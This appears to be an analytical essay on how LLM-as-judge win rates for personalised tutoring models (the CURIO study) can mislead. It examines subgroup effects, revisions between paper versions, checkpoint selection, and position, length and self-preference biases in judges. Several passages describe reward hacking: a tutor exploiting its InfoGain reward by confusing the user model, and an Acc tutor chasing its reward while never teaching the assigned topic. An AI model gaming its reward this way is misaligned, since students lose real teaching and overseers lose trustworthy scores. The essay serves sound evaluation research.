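Chance can't explain the zeros. By the rule of three, no wins in 158 comparisons puts the upper bound on the true win rate at about 2%, or 4% if there were only 79 independent pairs. DiffAcc's win rate is clearly above 50% with story students (63%) but not with hands-on students (51%, with an interval from about 43% to 59%). That isn't enough to show that DiffAcc helps one type more than the other, which requires testing the difference between the two rates. The difference is 12 points, with a margin of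 error of about 11 if the comparisons are independent and about 15 if each pair was judged twice. DiffAcc may well have helped mainly story students, but the evidence is weak.

Splitting the results also changes the error on the average. The variance of a single win-or-loss verdict has one part from chance within each type and another from the difference between types:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g w_g\,(p_g-p)^2$$

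For DiffEnt against the baseline, the total variance is 0.250, and the difference between types accounts for 0.230 of it. More than nine-tenths of the variation comes from which type of student the tutor met. The usual formula gives DiffEnt's 48% a standard error of 2.8 points, which is right if the researchers draw students at random. If they fix the split at half and half, only the variation within types remains, and the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. The 48% is then a very precise estimate for an even mix, but it can't be used for any other mix.

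### Results by group in other studies

Wan and colleagues assigned the students' preferences themselves, so they knew how to divide the results. Real users have no such labels, so researchers have to guess which groupings matter. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for these groupings in about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. About 72% of the votes cancelled out, meaning each was matched by an opposite vote on the same two models.

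That number doesn't prove that users disagree, because 72% of votes would also cancel if everyone had the same mild preference and chose model A over model B 64% of the time. Grouping the votes by language gives stronger evidence, since the models' fitted scores then spread out far more than in random groups of votes. This suggests that speakers of one language tend to agree with each other and disagree with speakers of others. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. The data don't identify the voters, so Moondra and colleagues couldn't separate differences between people from inconsistency in one person's votes.

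In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.43 for rankings calculated with Elo, a rating system from chess, and 0.04 for those calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, another way to turn wins and losses into scores.

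They conclude that overall rankings fail most users, but some of the divergence must be noise. The average user entered 59 different prompts, and 59 votes give each of 20 models only about six comparisons. A ranking based on so little data would differ from the overall ranking even if every user had the same taste. The two methods also used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 can't come from the users' preferences. Assigning all the votes at random to 115 imaginary users would show how low the correlations fall by chance.

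Larger groups give steadier results. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Tests with mostly young and mostly older participants could produce noticeably different rankings. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures disagreement between groups more directly, as the probability that two randomly chosen groups prefer opposite models. With only two types of student, that probability is 1 when DiffEnt is compared with the baseline and 0 when Acc is.

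Researchers can also group users by how unusual they are. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) used people's past reviews to measure how far each person was from the average user, then compared the more distinctive half with the rest. Personalisation helped both halves, but it helped the distinctive users more. A test dominated by typical users may therefore understate how much a personalisation method can help.

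Some studies report the score of the worst-served group alongside the average. *APPA* (2026), which trains one model for several groups with different preferences, gives both the mean and the minimum of the groups' scores. Using the minimum, the tutors' win rates over the baseline would be 92% for Acc, 73% for DiffLogAcc, 51% for DiffAcc and zero for both entropy tutors. *TriAlign* (2026), which examines whether personalised models stay truthful for every social group, also reports the gap between groups. A small gap can come with low scores. In that study, prompts that told the model to rely less on information about the user generally narrowed the gap, but they often lowered the average and the worst group's score too. InfoGain shows no gap against Acc because it lost every comparison with both types of student.

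The minimum tends to pick out whichever group's result was lowered most by chance. If two equally good tutors were compared 316 times, with the comparisons divided among ten types of student, either tutor's lowest win rate would average about 36% by chance alone. A low minimum is convincing when it is as extreme as the entropy tutors' zeros, or when it recurs for the same group in new conversations.

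## What changes with the judge's question and with the training run

Wan and colleagues ran a second set of comparisons in which Gemini judged the general quality of the teaching instead of its personalisation. Acc had the highest win rate over the baseline on personalisation, at 92.09%, but Gemini usually rated its lessons worse than the baseline's on quality, where Acc won only 12.66% of comparisons. DiffLogAcc won 75.95% on personalisation and 54.43% on quality.

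### Better adapted, worse taught

Both tables probably describe the same lessons. If so, the baseline won at most 25 of its 316 comparisons with Acc on personalisation but about 276 on quality. In at least 251 comparisons, nearly four-fifths of the total, the judge must have picked Acc's lesson as better adapted and the baseline's as the better lesson.

One of the paper's sample lessons suggests why. Acc was supposed to teach photosynthesis, but its lesson never covers it. A judge asked only whether a lesson suits a student's learning style has no reason to mark it down for that.

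Acc's added reward also ignores the subject matter, so explaining chlorophyll adds nothing to it. The tutor can keep earning it long after working out the student's style. The score at the end of the lesson should have pulled the tutor back towards teaching, but was apparently too weak. With DiffLogAcc, once the estimate has settled, the tutor can only improve the final score. This fits the project page, where Wan and colleagues write that the rewards based on changes in the estimate damaged quality less than the others.

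We can also use the two tables to work out limits on how often a tutor won on both questions, which a school would presumably want to know. Acc won on quality in only 12.66% of comparisons, so it can't have won on both more often than that. DiffLogAcc won 240 of its 316 comparisons on personalisation and 172 on quality, so it must have won on both in at least 96 of them (240 + 172 − 316), or 30%. The baseline beat it on both in at most 24%. The researchers have the individual verdicts and could report the exact shares.

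Asking the judge which lesson is better overall wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge would have to weigh adaptation against teaching, and readers of the table wouldn't know how it had weighed them.

### A lead of 28 verdicts

On the project page, Wan and colleagues describe DiffLogAcc's lessons as "significantly higher quality" than the baseline's. Its win rate of 54.43% comes from 172 wins to the baseline's 144. With 316 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected from equally good tutors. Two such tutors would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

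DiffLogAcc came close to the 176 wins it needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. But the interval widens to about 47–62% if the verdicts came from 158 pairs of lessons, each judged twice. Because there were six CURIO tutors to compare with the baseline, a correction for six tests would also require a larger lead.

The project page also makes a weaker claim, that CURIO preserves conversation quality if the researcher chooses a suitable reward. The same 54.43% win rate supports this claim much better than the stronger one, because it would be hard to reconcile with a true win rate far below 50%. DiffLogAcc therefore probably gained its advantage in personalisation without a large loss in teaching quality.

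### The prompt that trained the baseline

The quality comparison gives the baseline an advantage because the baseline was trained towards the criterion used to test it. Its only reward came from a model trained to predict a language model's choices between lessons. The language model made those choices using the same prompt that Wan and colleagues later used to judge quality.

The arrangement comes from Shani and colleagues (2024), who created Education Dialogue for *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They first had Gemini write complete lessons in which the student had a preferred way of learning and the teacher, who didn't know what it was, had a preferred way of teaching. In one printed example, a student asks to discuss the periodic table, and the teacher insists on lecturing until the student gives up. In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion.

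They then trained two smaller models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and the other the student. The two models produced new lessons, Gemini Ultra chose one from each pair of lessons, and a reward model learned to predict its choices.

The prompt for those choices describes a good lesson as one with clear, enthusiastic teaching, plenty of questions and active participation, in which the student feels free to ask for clarification or disagree. It includes an instruction to look at things other than whether the student understood the topic. The prompt doesn't mention learning styles, so a tutor trained on this criterion gains from adapting to them only if students take part more when they get the kind of lesson they prefer.

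(In its original form, the prompt also told the judge not to let the order of the lessons affect its answer. A researcher can't tell from that instruction alone whether the judge complied, so it doesn't replace an order swap.)

Shani and colleagues intended the overlap between reward and test. They wanted to know which training method best satisfied a given set of preferences. They state that the goal was to match Gemini Ultra's preferences rather than a person's, so it was natural to test the trained models with Gemini Ultra.

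CURIO's quality table, by contrast, is meant to show whether a tutor that adapts to its students teaches any worse as a result, and the overlap makes the table harder to interpret. Part of the baseline's advantage is legitimate, because it was trained only on the quality criterion while the CURIO tutors were also trained on a second reward. The table should measure any loss of quality caused by that second reward.

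The rest of the advantage comes from shared mistakes. The baseline learned to offer a "role-playing video" to everyone because its reward model overrated such lessons. If the reward model picked up this error from the labels, a judge with the same prompt may well overrate those lessons too, which would make the quality scores of both Acc and DiffLogAcc too low. If the error arose only in the reward model, Gemini wouldn't repeat it, and the bias would be smaller. Testing a quality prompt with different criteria on a judge from another model family would help show which is true. Acc's photosynthesis lesson suggests that a good part of its deficit would remain.

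The personalisation table has a milder overlap between training and judging, which favours CURIO. The three accuracy rewards depend on the student's true style, which is also given to the judge, while the baseline was trained without that information. The user model predicts the style and the judge assesses the lesson, but a tutor that keeps bringing up stories could score well on both.

The choice of judge can also change a win rate when the question stays the same. Shani and colleagues first compared eight training methods using Flan-T5 XL, a model with three billion parameters, and then compared four of them using Gemini Ultra. Both judges put the four methods in the same order. According to Flan-T5, the best method beat multi-turn RLHF, the method behind CURIO's baseline, in 58.8% of comparisons. According to Gemini Ultra it won 71.2% with the smaller teacher models and 86.1% with the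 larger ones. (One pair of mirror cells in the Gemini Ultra results adds up to 102%, so CURIO's table isn't the only one with this kind of discrepancy.)

### The same tutors in April and July

Wan and colleagues posted their paper on 4 April 2025 and revised it on 7 July. The personalisation win rates over the baseline are very different in the two versions.

| Tutor | April version | July version | Change in points |
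|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | 63% | 92.09% | +29 |
| DiffAcc | 75.25% | 57.28% | −18 |
| InfoGain | 74% | 6.96% | −67 |

In April, InfoGain looked like one of the better rewards, clearly ahead of Acc. By July it was the standard example of a reward that a tutor can exploit. Wan and colleagues published the paper in the NeurIPS proceedings later that year, with an abstract almost identical to the July one. The claim about conversation quality also changed, from improving it in the April introduction to maintaining it in the July abstract.

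A different sample of lessons from the same tutors couldn't have produced these changes. The April percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 comparisons per cell, compared with 316 in July. With samples of those sizes, DiffAcc's fall is about five standard errors, Acc's rise is about ten, and InfoGain's fall is more than 25.

A change in the baseline's strength can't be the whole explanation either. It would normally move every tutor's win rate in the same direction, but Acc's went up while the other two went down.

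The judge's prompt could have caused the difference. Acc's win rate drops by 79 points when the judge is asked about quality instead of personalisation, on what are probably the same lessons, so a question that mixed the two might easily produce something like April's 63%. The tutors may also have changed, either because of a new training run or because a different saved copy was tested. Nobody has established which of these was responsible, and more than one may have been.

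If the researchers kept the lessons from both versions, they could narrow down the cause of the difference by giving the April lessons to the July judge and the July lessons to the April judge. If InfoGain's April lessons still beat the baseline's about three times in four with the July judge, the difference must come from the lessons. If they almost always lose, it comes from the judging. This experiment needs only a few hundred new verdicts per cell and no training.

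The result for entropy training barely changed between the versions. In both, the tutor almost never beat the baseline with one type of student and nearly always did with the other. A tutor that teaches everyone in the same style produces such obvious mismatches that the details of the prompt and the training run may hardly matter. The explanation of that failure is therefore better supported than any ranking of Acc, DiffAcc and InfoGain.

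### Training the same model more than once

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of chance, because the model tries out random replies and a lucky early success can steer the rest of its training. Two runs with identical code and data may therefore produce tutors with different habits. A win-rate table based on one run per method presents the habits of that run as properties of the method.

Shani and colleagues measured this by training each method three times. For each cell, they compared every run of one method with every run of the other and averaged the nine results. They also report the standard deviation across the nine.

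In most cells, the standard deviation across the nine results was between one and three percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 1.25 points if each result came from 1,600 conversations. Win rates for multi-turn RLHF varied much more, with standard deviations between 5.3 and 7.7 points against five of its seven opponents. No comparison between two other methods had a standard deviation above 3.4 points.

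CURIO uses this method as its baseline and trains its own tutors with the same method plus the added reward. If a single run had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, two studies that each trained once could easily differ by up to 21 points (1.96 × √2 × 7.7). DiffAcc's 18-point fall between April and July is within that range, but Acc's 29-point rise and InfoGain's 67-point fall are outside it.

The comparison is rough, because three runs don't give a good estimate of the spread and the two studies used different models. Reward hacking could also make the variation much larger, since a tutor trained with InfoGain may or may not learn that it can get more reward by confusing the user model. Several runs of InfoGain might give a few win rates near 74% and a few near 7%, and the average would then be far from the win rate of any of the tutors. Printing the result of every run would be more informative.

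More conversations don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the training run. With 10,000 lessons per tutor, the sampling error would almost vanish, and the table would show very precisely how these particular tutors compare. But a researcher who wants to recommend a training method has to run it several times, which costs far more than extra verdicts from a judge.

### Choosing which copy to test

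Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and pick one for the final test. In the July version, Wan and colleagues shortlisted the checkpoints with the highest added reward and picked the one that did best on conversation quality. The first step can't apply to the baseline, which has no added reward.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward works well when a higher reward means a better tutor, but if the tutor has learned to exploit its reward, this rule selects the checkpoint that exploits it most. For InfoGain, that is the checkpoint best at swinging the user model's estimate back and forth. An earlier checkpoint, from before the tutor learned to do this, might have beaten the baseline comfortably. InfoGain's 6.96% may therefore be due as much to the selection rule as to the reward.

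The rule could also have helped Acc on personalisation and hurt it on quality. A checkpoint with the highest accuracy reward has conversations that make the student's style as obvious as possible, whether or not the student learns anything. The second step was meant to protect quality, but it could only choose among the checkpoints that passed the first.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest quality score can also exaggerate that score. Suppose a researcher compares ten checkpoints with the baseline, 316 times each, and all ten are exactly as good as the baseline. Their win rates will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest will be about 54% on average, which is close to DiffLogAcc's 54.43%.

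Whether choosing the checkpoint exaggerated the win rate depends on how many checkpoints were left at the second step and on whether the final table used new lessons. If the researcher picks the checkpoint with one set of lessons and fills the table with another, the exaggeration disappears, because a checkpoint's good luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Other researchers could also report the win rate at every saved checkpoint to show whether a high score lasted or appeared only once.

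### Random draws in the conversations

Even after training, a tutor model gives a different lesson each time, because both it and the simulated student write by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares having two models use the same random draws with having them use separate ones. The study found that sharing draws changes the win rates a judge produces and, with more than two models, can change their ranking. No number of additional samples removes the discrepancy.

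For example, suppose three draws are equally likely. Tutor A's lessons are worth 2, 4 and 6 points on these draws, and tutor B's are worth 3, 5 and 1. The judge always picks the lesson with more points.

| Draw | Tutor A | Tutor B | Winner on a shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | B |
| Second | 4 | 5 | B |
| Third | 6 | 1 | A |

When the tutors share a draw, B wins two times out of three. When each has its own draw, there are nine equally likely combinations. B's 3 beats only A's 2, its 5 beats A's 2 and 4, and its 1 beats nothing, so B wins three of the nine. Its win rate falls from 67% to 33% even though neither tutor has changed and the judge makes no mistakes.

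Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Separate draws give how often a randomly chosen lesson from B beats a randomly chosen lesson from A, while shared draws give how often B does better when both tutors get the same random draws. The figure from separate draws is closer to what a student would experience with one tutor or the other. The figure from shared draws can be useful for isolating the effect of a small change to a model. In a long dialogue, though, shared draws soon lose much of their meaning, because the student is answering two different tutors and the conversations diverge.

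Most win-rate tables use separate draws, and the ordinary standard error already includes the resulting noise if each comparison uses a new pair of lessons.

### Counting correct recommendations

CURIO's exercise task avoids the problems with the judge because a fixed rule decides which recommendation is correct. Wan and colleagues' model chose correctly 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after ordinary multi-turn training, and 87.5% after training with the best CURIO reward.

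The best CURIO model scores 19 points above the baseline. With 200 conversations per model, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about eight points, so the improvement is substantial even at the low end of the range. Picking the best of several CURIO models exaggerates the gap slightly, perhaps by three points. As in the tutoring experiment, more training runs would be needed to show how much of the gap depends on luck in training.

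The baseline is also a fairer comparison in the exercise task. In the tutoring experiment, it had no reward for serving the student's preference. In the exercise task, both it and the CURIO models earned their final reward only for a correct recommendation, which is also what the test counts. The CURIO models differ in having an added reward for learning about the customer during the conversation.

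Wan and colleagues found that the baseline did worse with new customers than with those used in training. They suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and the correct strategy, while the CURIO models learned to ask questions that told customers apart. The success rates are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly. A direct test would remove the telling details from each customer's first message. If they are right, the baseline should then lose more accuracy than the CURIO models, which can ask for the missing details.

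The entropy rewards, which produced the lopsided tutors, did well on this task, and DiffEnt came within the margin of error of the best model. A tutor can push a student towards hands-on activities and make the user model certain of the wrong style, but the correct exercise strategy depends partly on facts such as a customer's age and injuries, which an adviser can't change so easily by steering the conversation.

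Shani and colleagues also tested their training method on a task where a model sells a car and the reward is the sale price. Another language model extracts the price from the conversation, which is much easier than judging a lesson. When their method and RLHF both learned from preference data, theirs averaged 58.6 over five training runs and RLHF averaged 53.2, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.3.

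## Tests of judges for order, length and self-preference

A program can extract a sale price from a conversation, but deciding which of two lessons suits a student takes a judge, and the judge may respond to things unrelated to the student. Most tests have looked at the order of the two conversations in the prompt, their length, and whether the judge belongs to the same model family as either model it compares. A good test changes one of these and keeps everything else the same. This is easy for order, because swapping the conversations leaves their text unchanged, but harder for length and hardest for model family.

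### How often a swap changes the verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* includes an early, deliberately difficult test of order bias. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1 also favoured the label "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56%, and most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown second.

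Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* how much the order of the answers can change a win rate. They compared the open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 2.5% and 82.5%. The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect them, so a similar instruction in Education Dialogue's original prompt does little to prevent this bias.

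Two common measures of order effects are the flip rate and position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two conversations are swapped. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to one position. If a judge picks the conversation shown first in both orders for a share x of the pairs, and the one shown second in both orders for a share y, its flip rate is x + y and its position bias is |x − y|/2. A judge that chooses almost at random between similar conversations can therefore have a high flip rate and no position bias.

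Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and spring 2026. The table gives some of their results on MT-Bench questions. The last column converts each position bias into the share of verdicts for the favoured position, assuming no ties.

| Judge | Position bias | Verdicts for the favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 50.2% |
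| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 69.2% |

The two Gemini 2.5 models are at almost opposite ends of the list, so researchers need to name the exact model they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated its comparisons, as did Qwen 3 8B. A judge can be this consistent because it keeps favouring the same position.

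The 16 judges with measured flip rates had a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, so flip rates may differ in ordinary use.

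Small judges can be much less consistent when the order of the answers changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B.

The size of the bias also seems to depend on the material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 908 cases when the order was swapped. It favoured the second position both times in 794 of them and the first in only one. Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but I wouldn't assume that a low bias on one task would hold for tutoring lessons.

 

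### Why similar models produce more flips

Suppose a judge scores two conversations, A and B, and adds one point to whichever comes first. If A is three points better, it wins in either order, but if it is only half a point better, whichever conversation comes first wins. Randomness in the judge's choices has a similar effect. If a judge picks the better conversation with probability p on each reading, independently, its verdict flips after a swap with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and close to 50% when the two conversations are nearly equal.

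Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. Its verdicts were fairly stable once the answers' scores differed by three points or more on a ten-point scale. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found a weaker relationship when a model compared pairs of scientific papers. The model's verdicts were only slightly more consistent for pairs with larger gaps in review scores, perhaps partly because review scores are a noisy measure of quality.

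When one model is clearly better, the order of the answers may not affect which model wins. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times in each order on a pair of unequal models, and the same model won every run, even though individual verdicts varied. The study didn't test closely matched models at scale.

A judge that hesitates between two answers, but picks a given one with the same probability p in either order, flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this limit in *Who Judges Matters* to test four families of open models. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so order must have influenced both. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q would flip with probability q² + (1 − q)², and Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen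 2.5 (42.1%) stayed below the limit, so either hesitation or a milder position bias could explain their rates.

Flips also help to identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' first verdicts were correct on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict didn't flip and on 47–51% of those where it did, which is close to chance. The study also predicted flips from the judge's internal activations during the first reading. This might make some second readings unnecessary, but only with models whose internals the researcher can access.

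### Fixed order, random order and order swap

If the two models' answers always appear in the same order, the win rate includes the full position bias. GPT-4 would have put Vicuna level with ChatGPT in one order and far behind in the other. Randomising the order gives roughly the average of the two win rates, and judging every pair in both orders gives exactly the average, which is 37.5% for Vicuna.

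Averaging treats the two models equally, but it doesn't restore the verdicts that position decided. If position decides a share s of the comparisons, and A wins a share p of the rest, the average is

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1-s)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Strong position bias can make a real difference between models look small, even in a study that balances the order perfectly. If position decides 40% of comparisons and content decides the rest, a model that wins 70% of those decided on content will show a win rate of only 62%.

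For the same number of judgments, random order can cover twice as many pairs as an order swap. In the earlier 100-pair example, that would reduce the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.2. Random order is therefore more precise when new conversations are easy to obtain. An order swap shows which verdicts flip and makes better use of a limited set of conversations.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that swapping the order of the answers mitigated position bias better than random order for stronger judges, with reductions of 17% to 44%. They averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins, so a change from 51% to 49% affected the result far less than a change from 95% to 5%. Wang and colleagues compared swapping with repeating the question in the same order. Six readings by GPT-4 in one order agreed with people on 60.9%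 of the questions, and three readings in each order agreed on 62.5%. With ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. These are small gains on 80 questions, but swapping required no extra readings.

Personalisation studies often randomise the order in which the judge sees the replies. Kelley and Riedl (2026) did this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, where GPT-4o-mini compared replies written with and without a description of the user. They tested whether the personalised replies' share of wins differed from 50%. Position bias shouldn't create a false difference in this design, though it could hide a small real one.

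Gwak and colleagues went further and reported the win rates for each order. They tested six versions of their text-generation method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Three versions had the same win rate in both orders. The largest gap was between 65.0% when the new method came first and 58.75% when it came second. The percentages are consistent with 80 comparisons per order, which would make these 52 and 47 wins. Across all six versions, the new method would have won nine more comparisons out of 480 when it came first, a difference of just under two percentage points.

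Verdicts can flip even when the totals for the two orders are identical. A method that wins 52 of 80 comparisons in each order may have won the same 52 both times, or it may have won 24 pairs in both orders, 28 only when shown first and 28 only when shown second. In the second case, 70% of the pairs flipped. If a paper printed these counts as well as the totals, readers could tell which case applied.

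### Small p-values with the baseline always first

In their main comparison of voice models, Li and colleagues always showed the baseline as candidate A and the new model as candidate B. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, preferred the new model in both collections of recordings (p = 0.009 in the first, p < 10⁻¹³ in the second). The new model's win rate in the second collection was 69.3%.

The p-values come from a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. A small p-value is good evidence that Gemini favoured candidate B. But B was both the new model and the second candidate, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the new model from a preference for the second position. More conversations would make the p-value smaller in either case.

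Position bias alone could explain the second result only if the judge chose the second of two equally good candidates about 69% of the time. The most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' study reached that level, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closely related to the judge used here, favoured one position only about 54% of the time. However, that test used written answers, and the 54% figure doesn't show which position Gemini favoured.

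Other evidence suggests the new model really was better. Its win rate was 67.0% for turn-taking and 77.2% for handling interruptions, whereas a judge that chose only by position would have given similar results on both. The new model also did better on automatic measurements of timing. In the first collection, it stopped speaking at the right time after 100% of its short listener signals, compared with 57.1% for the baseline.

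In their randomised calibration test, Li and colleagues shifted one copy of each conversation by a second and asked the judge to choose between the copies. The judge preferred the original to the delayed copy by 18 to 8, and to the early copy by 21 to 5. This shows some sensitivity to timing, but the printed results combine both orders, so they don't measure position bias. Judging the 409 main comparisons again with the new model first would show how much of its lead came from its position.

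### Longer answers and length control

Judges may also prefer an answer because it is longer. To test this, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two.

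Norman and colleagues instead measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they take as a sign that the problem has shrunk considerably, though they warn that they used only one prompt. Their measure doesn't hold quality constant, so it could miss a bias toward longer answers if the longer answers in the test tended to be worse. The padding test avoids this problem, and repeating it with current judges and subtler padding would be useful.

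Researchers can correct for length with a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of winning changes with the difference in length:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \alpha + \beta(\ell_A-\ell_B)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, β measures the advantage of extra length, and α measures A's advantage at equal length. The researcher fits the equation to all the comparisons, then calculates A's win rate with the length difference set to zero. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares many models with one fixed opponent, publishes length-controlled win rates.

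If α is 0.2 and β is 0.8 per hundred words, A wins 73% of the comparisons in which its answer is 100 words longer. Its length-controlled win rate is 55%. The regression can separate the two effects only if the gap in length varies between comparisons. If A's answers were always 100 words longer, wins due to the extra words would be indistinguishable from wins for other reasons.

The correction goes wrong when the user wants longer answers. Suppose every user in the test likes detailed explanations, and model A has learned to provide them. A judge given this preference should favour the longer answers, and β will rightly be positive. Setting the difference in length to zero then removes 18 points from A's win rate, even though those points reflected successful personalisation.

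A single β fitted to a mixture of users may come out near zero, because extra length helps with users who want detail and hurts with users who want brevity. The regression would then make almost no correction, even if the judge were slightly biased towards long answers in both groups. Fitting a separate β for each type of user would reveal the opposite effects, but it still wouldn't separate the user's preference from the judge's bias. To separate the two, the researcher could estimate the bias from padded answers, where the extra words have no value to anyone, and subtract only that amount.

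Another option is to require replies to be similar in length, as Kelley and Riedl did within each task. This is reasonable for their question of whether information about a user makes a model more agreeable, but it would be a poor rule for testing whether a model can tell who wants a short answer.

### Conversations of unequal length

A conversation can be longer because it has more turns, or because the model or the user writes more in each turn. A tutor that asks good questions may get long answers from a student, and a judge that favours long transcripts would then score the tutor higher because of the student's words. Counting only the tutor's words avoids this problem but misses the effect of the additional turns.

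The tutor's quality may also affect the number of turns. One lesson may end after four turns because the student understood everything, and another because the student gave up. A regression treats these lessons as equally short. If good teaching shortens some lessons and lengthens others, correcting for length removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

Conversations are also difficult to pad. A researcher can add a redundant paragraph to a single reply without changing the question, but in a conversation, the student would have responded to that paragraph. Keeping the student's old responses makes the transcript unnatural, and generating new ones changes more than the length. A researcher could pad only the tutor's last turn, but this would test the judge's reaction to a longer final turn, not to a conversation that is longer throughout.

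Li and colleagues partly avoided the problem by taking excerpts from the same points in both models' conversations. This works when the user's messages are fixed. In tutoring, however, the sixth turn of one lesson may correspond to the third turn of another, and an excerpt could leave out the moment the tutor discovered the student's preference. Stopping every lesson after the same number of turns is simpler, but it favours tutors that adapt quickly over those that adapt well later.

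A table can at least give each model's average number of turns and words, along with its raw and length-controlled win rates. If the two rates agree, length probably matters little. If they differ, a reader needs to know whether the users wanted the extra length. Style raises similar questions, since a judge may respond to lists, enthusiasm or frequent mentions of the user's preference.

### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

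A judge may favour its own text or a related model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for this by comparing the judges' win rates with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion. They pointed out that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

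Later studies keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, in 9,312 judgments, with no model judging its own answers. They judged every pair in both orders and counted a pair as half a win if the verdict changed with the order. The table shows each family's average win rate from its own judge and from the other three. The last column shows the gap between the win rate a judge gives its own family and the average it gives the other families.

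| Family | Own judge | Other judges | Difference between judges | Gap over other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

(The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) The Qwen and Yi families have the same bias of 7.6 points after allowing for the other judges' ratings. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi neutral in the last column because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

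Differences between judges might still reflect differences in quality that only a judge from the same family as the model detects. Awuni and colleagues therefore added verdicts from two human annotators to their analysis, and the estimated family preference hardly changed. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so this check can't rule out small differences in quality.

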